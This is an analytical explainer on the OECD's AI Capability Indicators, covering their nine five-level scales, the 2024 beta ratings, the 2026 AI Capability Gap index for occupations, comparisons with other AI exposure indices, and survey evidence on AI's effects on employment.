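# How the OECD proposes to use its AI Capability Indicators in education and labour market policy

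## What the indicators measure and how they describe AI progress to policymakers

The OECD AI Capability Indicators are nine scales that rate what artificial intelligence can do against what people can do. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises its mostly wealthy member countries on economic and social policy, published a beta version in June 2025 and invited AI researchers and policymakers to criticise it. *From PISA to AI* (2025), an OECD blog post that accompanied the launch, gives the project's long-term aim as "a PISA for AI". PISA is the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, through which many governments know its education work.

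That team runs a project called AI and the Future of Skills (AIFS) at the OECD's Centre for Educational Research and Innovation. The OECD asked the project which human abilities AI and robots will continue to lack over the coming decades, and what education and training people will need if most of them are to develop some work-related abilities that machines lack. Answering either question requires knowing what AI can do now, and the project developed the indicators to try to find out. The OECD uses "capabilities" for machines and "abilities" for people.

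The OECD proposes that governments use the scales to follow AI progress without reading technical tests, to see which occupations' requirements AI is getting close to meeting, and to review teaching and curricula. When it published the scales, the OECD had not yet applied them systematically. The work on occupations followed in May 2026 with *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a working paper that introduces an AI Capability Gap index to measure how far AI is from meeting an occupation's requirements. The occupational and educational uses both depend on the scales describing AI correctly.

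### Nine scales with five levels

Six of the scales concern mental and social abilities: Language; Problem solving; Creativity; Social interaction; Knowledge, learning and memory; and Metacognition and critical thinking. The other three, Vision, Manipulation and Robotic intelligence, concern seeing and acting in the physical world. Metacognition is the ability to judge one's own thinking, such as knowing how likely one is to be right. Manipulation means handling objects. Robotic intelligence means acting independently in a physical environment, which draws on most of the other abilities. The team also drafted a scale for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the beta and published only in a technical volume.

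On every scale, level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 describes AI that can replicate all aspects of the corresponding human ability. The levels in between differ in kind, so AI must be able to do a new sort of thing to move up a level, and scoring a few more points on a test is not enough.

The OECD describes each level of manipulation, for example, through ordinary jobs for a robot. At level 1, the robot moves rigid, simply shaped objects in a tidy space, such as taking cereal boxes from fixed spots in a warehouse and putting them into cases. It usually fails if anything is out of place. A level 2 robot copes with some clutter and with objects that lie at random within a set area. It can pick toy blocks off a table and put them in a container, but it has trouble with slippery or elastic objects and with turning an object to a precise angle. A level 3 robot can set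 a table for a meal among distractions and with shiny or awkwardly shaped objects. A level 4 robot can unload a dishwasher, finding the right item among several that partly hide one another, though it works less efficiently than a person. A level 5 robot matches a skilled human under strict time limits in any environment, for example when helping someone to dress or in search and rescue.

### How the OECD arrives at a rating

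A current rating is the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably at a given date. *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* (OECD, 2025), the report's chapter on method, explains that every scale would ideally rest on formal tests with comparable results for machines and people, but no such tests exist for many abilities. The OECD therefore uses benchmarks (standard tests on which developers compare AI systems) where it can, adds competitions and analyses of individual systems, and relies on expert judgement for the rest. According to the OECD, 32 experts wrote the technical chapters and another 25 reviewed them.

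Policymakers see the same kind of number for every scale, but some scales rest on much more evidence than others. For Vision, the experts sampled 120 computer vision applications from a database of more than 600. Half performed at level 2, a substantial number at levels 1 and 3, three at level 4 and none at level 5. The experts also collected judgements on 32 component skills from the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT-4o. Both bodies of evidence pointed to level 3. Social interaction has few useful benchmarks, so the experts instead analysed some well-known systems, including Sony's social robot AIBO. Creativity has no comprehensive benchmark.

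The experts finalised the beta ratings in November 2024. The table lists these ratings from the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* (2025), with the main things AI still had to do to reach the next level.

| Scale | Beta rating | What the next level required |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Interpreting context appropriately; continuous learning; more languages with little training data |
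| Social interaction | 2 | Reading body language and inferring intentions |
| Problem solving | 2 | Reliably turning an everyday description into a structured problem |
| Creativity | 3 | Refining work over several attempts and fitting it to a changing context |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Integrating unfamiliar information and evaluating its own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Learning step by step from the world; noticing gaps in its knowledge |
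| Vision | 3 | Coping with large changes in lighting and objects; improving from feedback |
| Manipulation | 2 | Working in moderate clutter with more varied objects |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Carrying out multi-step tasks and collaborating with people reliably |

Every rating is a 2 or a 3, which the OECD acknowledges is an indirect result of how it built the scales. It put the steps AI had already achieved at the bottom and those still to come at the top, so the state of the art was likely to fall near the middle. A rating of 3 for both Vision and Creativity does not mean that AI is equally close to human performance in both.

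The rating of 3 for Language is also less certain than it looks. It applies to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from enormous quantities of text. The experts placed LLMs at the threshold between levels 2 and 3. The models had most of what level 3 requires, but they could not reason soundly or learn dynamically, and they tended to "hallucinate", that is, to produce false information. The OECD settled on 3. Its blog post reports the final rating accurately but does not mention that it was borderline.

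The Language rating of 3 also depended on which version of the rule was applied. The overview chapter requires a system to possess "most aspects" of a level consistently and reliably, but in the method chapter a rating means that AI can simulate "all aspects" of the capability up to that level. Under the stricter wording, Language would have been rated 2. The short description beside the rating also refers to "advanced logical and social reasoning ability", while the full scale includes only "some forms of problem solving, logic and social reasoning". A minister who read only the summary table would conclude that AI reasoned at an advanced level, when weak reasoning was one of the main reasons it nearly missed level 3.

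Each rating in the table also describes the whole field, not a particular system. The 2 for Problem solving was based on symbolic AI, older software that follows explicit rules and logic. Symbolic programs were already superhuman at narrow jobs such as planning logistics. LLMs could take in a problem in everyday language, a level 3 skill, but they were brittle, and the OECD put them nearer level 1 for the kinds of problem they could handle. Similarly, the example behind the 3 for Creativity was AlphaZero, Google's game-playing program, while LLMs were "typical level 2 systems". No single system in 2024 had the profile in the table, so an official considering buying a chatbot would have needed the commentary underneath to judge what it could do.

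### Why the OECD compares AI with people

The OECD's first argument for the scales is that benchmark scores are hard for non-specialists to interpret. The blog post gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which scored 0.893 on the MMLU-Pro benchmark. A non-specialist cannot tell from that score whether AI is ready for use throughout the economy or which human abilities it can replicate. Good test results also often fail to carry over to real use, as Lee Tiedrich wrote in July 2026 in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an OECD guest post that draws on the *International AI Safety Report* of the same year. Benchmarks go out of date as AI improves, while human abilities change very little, so the OECD expects a scale that ends in human performance to keep its meaning.

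Lists of work tasks are another way to describe what AI can do, and labour economists have used them successfully. But the OECD objects that a modern economy contains thousands or tens of thousands of distinct tasks, too many for anyone to take in, and that a single task usually needs several abilities, which the same advance in AI may affect differently. The OECD also discusses the Economic Index, for which researchers at the AI company Anthropic matched millions of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, to tasks in O*NET, the US database of occupations. The index covers what people do with a chatbot and leaves out most of the physical and social side of work.

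The indicators are a convincing way to communicate AI progress but a weaker way to measure it. Nine abilities are easier to grasp than ten thousand tasks, and "can set a table but cannot yet unload a dishwasher" is more useful to a ministry than a decimal. But the scales rely on benchmarks wherever they exist, so if a test overstates what AI can do, the rating will too, unless an expert notices and lowers it. The experts did this in 2024, when they lowered LLMs' rating on Problem solving because the models were brittle. Much of what the indicators add to the raw scores is therefore expert judgement, which has to be recent to be of much use.

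Human ability fixes the top of each scale, but the lower levels are based on the history of AI, and the OECD expects to revise them. One reason is that the scales place abilities related to hallucination at different levels. Hallucination disappears at level 5 of the Knowledge scale and critical thinking appears at level 5 of the Language scale, but AI critically evaluates its own knowledge from level 3 of the Metacognition scale. The OECD concedes that it may have to harmonise these levels. It also wants to add capabilities, deal with overlaps between the scales and account for systems in which several AI agents work together.

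### Monitoring, company claims and general intelligence

The OECD expects this plain-language account to help governments with specific tasks. One is the regular monitoring that, according to the OECD, the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires. The scales could give regulators and the public a shared vocabulary for that monitoring, but the OECD does not link any level on any scale to a particular duty under the Act.

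It also says that the indicators let policymakers independently verify what technology leaders claim about AI. The level descriptions could help an official ask good questions. If a company announces a household robot, the official could ask whether it works in a cluttered kitchen with unfamiliar objects, and whether it needs a person to confirm what it is doing. But verifying the answers requires testing the new robot, and a rating of the field from before its launch cannot replace that test.

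The OECD suggests level 5 on all nine scales as a possible benchmark for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as AI that matches the full range of human cognitive and social abilities. Google DeepMind defines a superhuman AGI as one that outperforms every human at every task, a definition the OECD considers too abstract to measure. AI has tended to advance faster in some abilities than in others. A profile of nine ratings can show these differences, which a single verdict of "AGI" or "not AGI" would hide.

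Level 5 on every scale is an odd end point for AI progress. Manipulation and Robotic intelligence are physical scales, so a system that outperformed every scientist but could not help someone put on a coat would fall short, even though the OECD's own description of AGI mentions only cognitive and social abilities. The human standard also varies between scales. The OECD acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. In Creativity, level 4 already matches the general population, and level 5 includes writing an internationally bestselling, critically acclaimed autobiography. In Metacognition, the level 5 example is an assistant that has to find a computer file with a name related to an eclipse and e-mail it to someone called Jason, which most office workers could do.

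The indicators' highest levels have too few tests. For Manipulation, the OECD found 11 benchmark tasks at the lower levels but nothing that comprehensively covers levels 4 and 5. Experts supplied estimates for the higher levels where solid measures were missing. Governments would therefore have no agreed way to check a company's claim that it had reached level 5 on every indicator.

### What has happened since November 2024

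The ratings are now two years old. They predate OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, two early "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The experts had seen only a preview of OpenAI's o1, and thought it still too brittle for level 3 on Problem solving. They rated agentic systems, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, as they stood in 2024. The OECD left agentic systems released in 2025 to the next edition.

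Some kinds of progress may not show in the ratings even after an update, because of how the OECD worded the levels. On the Problem solving scale, level 2 covers problems stated in the conventional terms of a discipline, and level 3 covers problems stated in everyday language. An open conjecture in mathematics is stated in mathematical terms, so by this wording it is a level 2 problem, and an AI system that proved one would not necessarily raise AI's rating. The scale ranks problems mostly by how untidy they are and takes little account of how deep they are, so a government that looked only at the rating could miss such an advance. The commentary also needs rechecking, even when the rating stays the same. For example, the OECD wrote that LLMs could not produce anything substantially distinct from existing human knowledge, but that was a judgement about the models of 2024 and can't be assumed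 to hold for later ones.

The manipulation scale works in a similar way. The OECD gives handling materials in a controlled factory as an example of level 2, so robots could become much faster and more reliable on production lines, and change factory work a good deal, without a change in the rating. The OECD expects level 2 machines to affect jobs wherever firms can standardise the objects and the surroundings.

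Some of the evidence for Metacognition was already out of date when it was published. In the chapter with the full scales, the OECD names GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as state-of-the-art models and places them generally at levels 2 to 3. In the overview chapter, which discusses the newer GPT-4o and the preview of o1, it gives a single rating of level 2.

The OECD planned from the start to update the indicators. It intended to develop a method during 2025 and make the first update at the beginning of 2026. According to the blog post, the next edition would rate models such as o3 and R1.

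That edition had not appeared by the middle of 2026. The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, which drew comments on a European Commission forum in February 2026, still described the indicators as a beta version and listed two priorities for the year, keeping them up to date and linking them to jobs. The work on jobs moved faster. At a conference session in April, the OECD's *AI's Implications for work* (2026), the team introduced a database of occupations that it had built on the indicators. By June the project's page, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed the exposure measure from May but no new edition of the ratings. Until one comes out, a ministry that wants a current picture has to compare this year's AI systems with the level descriptions itself, which is the technical work the OECD meant to spare it.

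The OECD also planned a panel of experts, modelled on a University of Chicago panel of economists, that would answer monthly questions about AI's capabilities. It planned to recruit the experts in 2025 and start the surveys in 2026, but the June page showed no survey results. The OECD also plans new tests for the levels that lack them, with a first workshop scheduled for 2026 and initial development for 2027, so neither is late yet. It has opened an online repository where researchers can submit AI tests, and its experts are to judge which ones are good enough for future ratings.

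## How AI capability levels are matched to occupations

To tell how close AI is to meeting an occupation's demands, a government needs to know the level the occupation requires on each scale and the level AI has reached. The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators*, a chapter of the 2025 report that launched the scales, sets out a way to find the required levels.

The same level descriptions are used to rate both AI and occupations. A rater reads a description of a job, compares it with the five levels of a scale, and decides which level a worker or a machine would need to do the job effectively. The rater can judge the whole occupation or one task within it. Repeating this for all nine scales gives the occupation's capability requirements, a profile of nine numbers that the OECD can compare with AI's nine ratings.

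### The 2025 proposal

The OECD proposed to begin by asking job experts to judge the requirements of a representative sample of occupations and tasks. O*NET, which describes about 900 occupations, and ESCO, its European counterpart, together contain tens of thousands of tasks, far too many for a survey. The OECD therefore planned to estimate the remaining requirements from the experts' judgements, using "AI-based techniques and statistical inference". It chose O*NET as a base because few databases describe jobs in as much detail and many countries have adopted part of its classification or compared their own with it.

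Once every occupation has a profile, the OECD can compare the required level on each scale with AI's rating. A requirement of 4 and a rating of 2 leave a gap of 2. The OECD wrote in 2025 that full automation becomes possible if AI meets the requirement on every scale. If AI meets only some requirements, the OECD expects people and AI to share the work, with people supplying the abilities AI lacks. According to a summary on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, the OECD's technical report of November 2025 also introduced an "AI Catch-Up Index" to link the indicators to data on occupations. The index the OECD published in May 2026 is called the AI Capability Gap index.

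The survey would ask experts for an unusual judgement, because the OECD wrote the level descriptions for machines, while people bring a full command of language and social life to any job, whether or not the job needs it. Experts would have to rate only what the work demands and ignore what the worker can do. For example, if a bookkeeping clerk phones a supplier about a missing invoice, an expert who listened to the call might rate the job higher on Social interaction than one who only read a list of the clerk's duties. Industrial-organisational psychologists study what jobs require of people, but most research on AI and work has come from labour economics and computer science, according to O*NET's *AI Impact Review*. Mistakes in the experts' ratings would also spread, because the OECD would estimate thousands of other requirements from the sample.

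### A worked example from teaching

The OECD gives the example of a task that O*NET lists for teachers, adapting methods and materials to students' different needs and interests. The OECD judged that this task requires level 5 in Language, because a teacher has to give clear instructions and tailor feedback to students who differ in skill, cultural background and learning style. It also chose level 5 for Social interaction, because the teacher builds rapport, copes with ambiguity and responds to students' emotions. It chose level 4 for Problem solving, because the teacher has to work out what is stopping a student or group from understanding in a complicated social setting, and then find a way around it.

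The table subtracts the beta ratings from these requirements. The subtraction is only an illustration, and the OECD says the required levels are tentative until experts have reviewed them.

| Scale | Level the task requires | Beta rating of AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Social interaction | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The gaps add up to 7, and the largest is in Social interaction. The total would be 8 if the OECD had rated Language at 2, which it nearly did. It would also be higher if a school considered only chatbots, because the experts placed LLMs nearer level 1 in Problem solving.

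Adding the gaps assumes that all levels are the same size, but the way the OECD built the scales does not ensure that the two missing levels in Language are as hard for AI to reach as the two in Problem solving. The total of 7 is therefore much harder to interpret than each separate gap, for which an official can look up the levels in between and read what AI still has to learn to do.

### The 2026 exposure measure

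*The OECD AI exposure measure* extends the matching from a single example to whole occupations across the economy. The AI Capability Gap index combines the gaps between AI's capabilities and an occupation's requirements on the nine scales into one number. A lower number means that AI is closer to meeting those requirements.

The OECD had proposed to study tasks as well as occupations. But it left task-level analysis and assessments of individual countries for later, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. It also became more cautious about what it means for AI to have all the capabilities an occupation requires. In 2025 it linked this to full automation, but in 2026 it stressed that the index does not predict automation or job loss, which also depend on costs, regulation and the choices of firms and societies.

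The OECD wants the index to help governments think about the next 5 to 10 years, but it compares occupations with AI's "current" capabilities. When the index came out, the beta was still the latest edition of the ratings the OECD had published.

InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks* (2026) gives the following values for the highest- and lowest-ranked groups. Digital Watch lists the four lowest groups in the same order.

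| Occupational group | AI Capability Gap index |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Educational instruction | 5.8 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

Within the office group, billing clerks, word processors, file clerks, data entry keyers, and bookkeeping and auditing clerks all scored at or near zero. This is plausible for the routine part of their work but less so for the exceptions. On the beta ratings, a gap of exactly zero would mean that a job never requires more than level 2 in Metacognition and critical thinking. But an auditing clerk who finds an entry that makes no sense may have to integrate unfamiliar information and evaluate their own knowledge, which are both level 3 abilities.

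The low value for production is consistent with the Manipulation scale, on which AI is already rated as able to handle materials in a controlled factory. A job that requires no more than this has no gap on that scale.

The occupations with requirements furthest from AI's capabilities include chief executives, ophthalmologists, anaesthesiologists, psychiatrists, firefighters, lawyers and judges. These jobs differ widely, but each combines several demanding requirements. The OECD describes jobs like these as requiring contextual judgement, interpersonal understanding, complex decisions and responsibility. But none of the nine scales measures responsibility, so a judge's accountability for a verdict can affect the index only if people in responsible jobs also need high levels of the abilities the scales do cover.

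The value of 5.8 for education is lower than the 7 for the single teaching task above, even though the index covers nine scales and the example only three. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the education group includes jobs other than teaching and the OECD chose a task that shows how demanding teaching can be. But the difference suggests that ratings depend heavily on whether a judge is thinking of an occupation's hardest task or its ordinary work.

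### Equal totals and a one-level rise

Two occupations can have the same total gap for different reasons. A data entry keyer and a warehouse worker may both count as highly exposed, as InvestmentNews points out, but the keyer's work is close to what language and reasoning systems can do, while the warehouse worker's is close to what robots and machine vision can do. For example, a job with gaps of 2 in Language and 2 in Problem solving has the same total, 4, as a job with gaps of 2 in Manipulation and 2 in Robotic intelligence. A better language model would bring AI closer to doing the first job but not the second, and workers in the two jobs who wanted to retrain would need different advice.

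The OECD also calculated the effect of a one-level improvement in AI's cognitive capabilities. In the invented example, the total for the first job would fall from 4 to 2 and the total for the second would stay at 4. In the OECD's results, as InvestmentNews reports them, high exposure spreads beyond clerical work to workers in computing, mathematics, business or finance, and to some managers and life scientists. AI could then also do almost all the tasks in administrative occupations, according to *Competencias basicas de los adultos e IA* (2026), a study of adult skills that draws on the index, by the Spanish research institute Funcas. Programmers and financial analysts do most of their work at a desk, so once the cognitive gaps shrink, they have little physical work to limit their exposure.

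Teaching would change less. If AI gained a level in Language and in Problem solving, the gaps for the teaching task would fall to 1 on each of those scales, but the gap in Social interaction would remain at 3. The total gap would drop from 7 to 5, with more than half of it in Social interaction.

Although one level is a big step on these scales, the scenario may already apply, because the beta ratings date from 2024. If an update moved AI up a level on the cognitive scales, the scenario would be a better guide to the present than a ranking based on the beta ratings.

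### Why other indices rank jobs differently

Some of the exposure indices that economists built before the OECD's rank occupations in nearly the opposite order. Funcas' *Inteligencia artificial y mercado de trabajo en Espana* (2026) explains that on the AI Occupational Exposure index, by Edward Felten and colleagues, exposure rises with an occupation's median pay and the education it requires. Teaching usually requires a degree, so such an index tends to place it among the more exposed occupations, while the OECD places it among the least exposed. According to the International Labour Organization's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), older measures of computerisation rated low-paid, repetitive jobs as more exposed, but recent indicators built on AI's capabilities give higher scores to cognitive, analytical, administrative and managerial work.

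Using the OECD's index, Funcas found that exposure is concentrated in the occupations with the lowest cognitive demands. Across the major occupational groups, the correlation between the size of the gap and average cognitive demand was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect positive correlation.

The indices differ much less on clerks. An index that Mariagrazia Squicciarini of UNESCO worked on uses LLMs to assess how suitable individual tasks are for AI, and it also ranks clerical support highest. The indices differ most on professional jobs, mainly because they treat difficulty differently.

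Seamans (2024), one of Felten's co-authors, described their method in a presentation. Crowdsourced judgements link ten applications of AI, such as language modelling and image generation, to 52 human abilities. Weights from O*NET then turn these links into exposure scores for 800 occupations. The more a job draws on abilities related to AI, the higher its score. Lawyers read and write a lot, so progress in language modelling counts towards their exposure. The OECD instead considers how well lawyers have to read and write. The more skill the job requires, the wider the gap between its demands and AI's capabilities, so the reading and writing that raise lawyers in the exposure ranking lower them in the OECD's.

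Tyna Eloundou and colleagues calculated another influential set of scores in 2023. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) describe the measure as the percentage of an occupation's tasks that an LLM tool can help with. A chatbot that rewrites a worksheet for three reading levels helps with the earlier teaching task, so the task would count as exposed on this measure, although it is far beyond AI's capabilities on the OECD's scales. The teacher still decides which student gets which version and notices who is upset.

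The OECD's method is also more likely to rate physical work as exposed than an index that covers only what an LLM can help with. It has separate scales for Manipulation and Robotic intelligence, and their lower levels describe simple physical jobs that machines can already do. This helps explain why production and food preparation rank near the top.

Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, argues that the scores by Felten's and Eloundou's teams largely capture how cognitive a job is. If so, they would rank professionals highly but give a government little information about AI. The OECD's index may have the same problem in the opposite direction. Every beta rating is a 2 or a 3, so subtracting the ratings lowers each requirement by nearly the same amount and changes the order of occupations little. The ranking would then come mostly from the requirements, and six of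 the nine scales concern mental and social abilities. A correlation of 0.87 between the gap and cognitive demand is about what one would expect from that design, so it is weak evidence that the index is right about AI. The correlation also uses averages for large groups, which usually gives a higher figure than using individual occupations.

Data on how workers use AI can test some of these indices. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) used a nationally representative US survey and found that exposure scores explain some, but far from all, of the differences in AI use between occupations and tasks. In most of the occupations and tasks where people use generative AI, fewer than half of the workers use it. Usage data would be a poor test of the OECD's index, because a lawyer can use a chatbot every day while AI is still far from able to do a lawyer's job.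 Measures of assistance and use are more helpful to a ministry that wants to know whose work will soon involve AI. The OECD's index is better suited to identifying where AI might meet all of a job's requirements, although a single total is an awkward measure even of that.

### How one missing capability can block a job

Adding up a job's gaps across the scales can mislead about how exposed it is to AI. Suppose one job has a gap of 1 on each of four scales, and another has a gap of 3 in Social interaction and no other gaps. The second job appears more exposed because its total is 3 and the first job's is 4. But if AI gained one level on every scale, it would meet all the requirements of the first job and still be two levels short in the second. If the second job depends on dealing with people, AI cannot do it alone, however good it is at everything else.

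Food preparation may be an example of this. Its index of 2.5 is among the lowest, but the OECD gives unloading a dishwasher as an example of level 4 in Manipulation, where AI's beta rating is 2. For a kitchen job that includes this chore, manipulation could account for most of the total gap, and a restaurant would still need someone to do the work. The OECD's 2025 proposal allowed for this by limiting full automation to cases where AI has every capability required. Adding up the gaps loses that condition, but publishing the largest single gap beside each total would restore much of it.

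Some obstacles do not appear on the scales. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), which sorts 921 US occupations by how AI may change them, gives several reasons why a job can survive even when AI can do many of its tasks. For example, customers may want to deal with a person, or an institution may need a human who is accountable. OpenAI has an interest in a reassuring account of AI and jobs, but the same reasons apply to the OECD's index, even for occupations with a gap of zero.

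A single profile for each occupation also hides differences between people with the same job title. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) makes this criticism of most existing indices, which assume that everyone in an occupation does the same tasks. The OECD's index gives the same score to a clerk who processes forms all day at a large insurer and a clerk at a small firm who also answers the phone and calms angry customers.

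## Using the capability gaps in labour market policy

The gaps indicate whether AI could fully automate a task or would have to share it with people. But a government can't set policy on the gaps alone, because they don't show what people want AI to do. The OECD therefore proposes a structured discussion with people from the occupation, which would lead to vignettes, short scenarios of how people and AI might share the work.

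### The discussion with the occupation

Participants would consider whether society ever wants AI to do a task, whether AI systems that can do it exist or are on the way, and how people would need to adjust to work with those systems.

Suppose a benefits office employs clerks to check claims for housing support, and AI has every capability the checking requires. The participants might be happy for AI to check that a form is complete, but still want a person to decide on every refusal. They would then have to find out whether a suitable product exists. A capability gap of zero doesn't show that one does, because the ratings describe the AI field as a whole, and the capabilities a job needs may be spread over several systems that nobody has combined.

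The question about adjustments could be the hardest. If AI handles the simple claims, the clerks will see only the difficult ones, and new clerks will lose the easy cases they used to learn the rules on. The office would have to train them another way.

One weakness of the procedure is that the OECD would ask people from the occupation concerned whether society wants AI to do a task, although that is a question for everyone. The clerks know the work best, but their own jobs are at stake, and the people claiming support would suffer most from a wrong refusal. The OECD also wants the industry, education and training providers, and AI experts to vet the vignettes. They would add expertise, but a ministry would still need to involve the public.

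The discussions would also take too much time for any ministry to hold one for each of the tens of thousands of tasks in the occupational databases. Ministries could therefore sensibly start by using the gaps to choose which occupations to discuss.

### The pandemic vignette

The OECD's example vignette is about a public health emergency. In it, AI has reached the midpoint of the Problem solving scale, one level above its beta rating. This AI is strong in natural science, medicine and engineering, has moderate physical abilities, and is weaker at social and ethical reasoning.

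In the story, a contagious disease carried by mosquitoes breaks out during a very hot summer and spreads to major cities. An AI system spots it by analysing separate sets of data and recommends that the authorities declare a pandemic. Other systems search for a treatment, and one finds a link to a rare neurological condition. AI helps to design a vaccine, and thousands of doses are ready within days. The table shows how people and AI divide the work.

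| Part of the response | AI systems | People |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and containment | Find the outbreak, model its spread from news and social media, and identify promising measures | Direct the public and private response, and put the measures into effect |
| Research | Form hypotheses and run experiments in dozens of robotic laboratories | Carry out targeted experiments in mice and see that AI's protocols are followed |
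| Supplies | Help governments manage medical stocks and distribute them fairly | Make sure that vaccines reach the public |
| Crisis management | Supply analysis and possible solutions | Co-operate with others and reason about ethics |

The vignette is easier to discuss than a row of gaps. An official can see, for example, that people in this future still need manual and visual skills for laboratory work, which might influence how many technicians a country trains. The vignette also shows a problem that the ratings would not. The OECD leaves ethical reasoning to people, but in the vignette AI helps to ensure that medical supplies are shared fairly, and deciding what is fair is an ethical question. Health officials discussing the vignette would probably notice this.

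But the OECD adapted the example from Gil and Selman's 2019 roadmap for AI research in the United States rather than drawing it from such a discussion, so it shows the format without testing the procedure. The example also covers a whole emergency involving many occupations, so a labour ministry would learn little from it about how many epidemiologists or laboratory technicians would be needed, or what would happen to their pay.

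### Mapping places and the wider economy

The OECD also suggests applying the method to countries and their regions, so that governments can see which places are more exposed and respond. The simplest way would be to combine each occupation's gap with the number of local people who work in it.

However, regional averages could mislead. If half of a town's workers were in office support, with an index of 0.8, and half in education, with 5.8, the town's average would be 3.3. A town where everyone worked in occupations with an index of 3.3 would have the same average, but nobody there would be in a job that AI could nearly do. A map showing the share of workers in occupations with small gaps would be more useful.

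A national map also needs national data on jobs, because O*NET describes American occupations, and a clerk in Warsaw may do different work from a clerk in Ohio. *Artificial Intelligence and Employment* (2022), an earlier OECD study of 23 member countries, dealt with this problem by using the Survey of Adult Skills to let the same occupation's exposure to AI vary by country.

A high regional score also does not mean that a region will lose jobs. In earlier work, the OECD found that a small but significant number of regions had lost jobs to automation over a decade, and that new jobs outnumbered the lost ones. It could not tell whether the people who lost their jobs got the new ones. Its *Employment Outlook* for 2026 links exposure to digital technologies with lasting growth in regional employment, according to the news site Electron Libre. Digital technologies include much more than AI, so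 this is only indirect evidence about the gap index.

Governments also need to know which workers could cope with losing a job. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) scores 356 US occupations on how well their workers could move to another job. Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter most exposed to AI, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million were highly exposed and had little capacity to adapt, mostly in clerical and administrative roles. The paper's exposure measure is not the OECD's, but the OECD also finds the smallest capability gaps in office work. A ministry with a limited retraining budget would have good reason to start with clerical and administrative workers.

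According to Digital Watch, future work may extend the index to single tasks, scenarios and macroeconomic models. The OECD might use the index in models it already has. One estimates the productivity gains from AI in the G7 economies over ten years by combining the gains measured in particular activities with how exposed those activities are to AI and likely rates of adoption. The OECD paper *AI meets trade* (2026) adds trade between countries and covers the OECD and G20 economies. Its scenarios vary both AI's capabilities and how widely firms adopt it.

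The index would not fit easily into models of this kind. They require an estimate of how much work AI can speed up, and AI can speed up work long before it can do a job alone. Task-level analysis would help, since it could identify tasks with small gaps within an occupation that has a large gap overall.

### Between capability and employment

*The OECD AI exposure measure* lists adoption, regulation, organisational change and social choice among the factors that will determine AI's actual effects. The effects on billing clerks, for example, whose index is at or near zero, can depend heavily on these factors.

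A clerk's employer first has to adopt AI. In August 2026, 44% of employed respondents to a European Central Bank survey used AI at work at least weekly, but only about 18% used it daily, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*. The system also has to be worth paying for. The ILO points out that exposure indicators cover what is technically possible to automate, which may not be profitable. Users in the ECB survey who said AI had not increased their output most often cited the time it took to check and correct its results. Even if the system pays for itself, the law may require a person to approve certain bills, or the firm may keep its records in a form the system can't use.

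Adoption can also raise employment. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) separates the effect of higher productivity across a firm from the effect of changes in what each type of worker does. If AI takes over part of the clerks' work but lowers the firm's costs enough to bring in many more customers, the firm may need as many clerks as before. Jeffrey Roach, chief economist at the US brokerage LPL Financial, says this is happening at diagnostic imaging centres, which are hiring because cheaper scans have increased demand, while demand for bookkeeping has fallen. His examples, reported in InvestmentNews, come from one month of US payroll figures.

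The effect can also differ between two people with the same job title. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) explains that AI may replace a worker if it can do all of their tasks, but if it can do only some, the worker may concentrate on the others. The outcome depends partly on how a firm divides tasks between junior and senior staff.

### Evidence from employers and payrolls

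The OECD's 2022 study *Artificial Intelligence and Employment* adapted the measure of AI exposure by Felten's team, described earlier, and compared it with employment growth between 2012 and 2019. It found no clear relationship overall. In occupations where people used computers a lot, employment grew faster where exposure was higher. Where they used computers little, there was some evidence that higher exposure went with slower growth in working hours. The study suggests that workers with good digital skills might be better able to use AI and move on to more valuable tasks. The data predate the wide use of chatbots, so they can't settle anything about today's AI, but the findings are a reason not to read exposure as a count of jobs at risk.

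On 1 December 2026 the OECD published results from new surveys of more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers. It found no widespread displacement, and few firms said AI had played a major part in reducing their staff. *The employment impact of AI* (2026) gives the number of countries surveyed as 14, but the OECD's survey page lists 13, including two where it surveyed only workers.

Kommersant's *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026), a Russian newspaper article on the surveys, reports that over the previous year 39% of employers that used AI had increased their staff and 11% had cut it, while 12% of other employers had made cuts. The similar rates of cuts are reassuring, but firms that use AI may have been growing faster anyway, in which case AI could have eliminated some jobs without pushing their rate of cuts above that of other employers. For the coming year, 71% of the employers using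 AI expected it to have no effect on staff numbers, while 16% of workers seriously feared losing their job to it.

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, who gave similar answers about the past. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years, whereas employees expected a rise of 0.5%.

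Polls of workers can undercount job losses to AI. In Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026), Jeffrey Dixon reports that about 3% of US workers had lost a job to AI, while 6% had moved into a role that AI created. But the poll behind these figures covered 1,250 employed adults, so it left out anyone who had lost a job and not found another.

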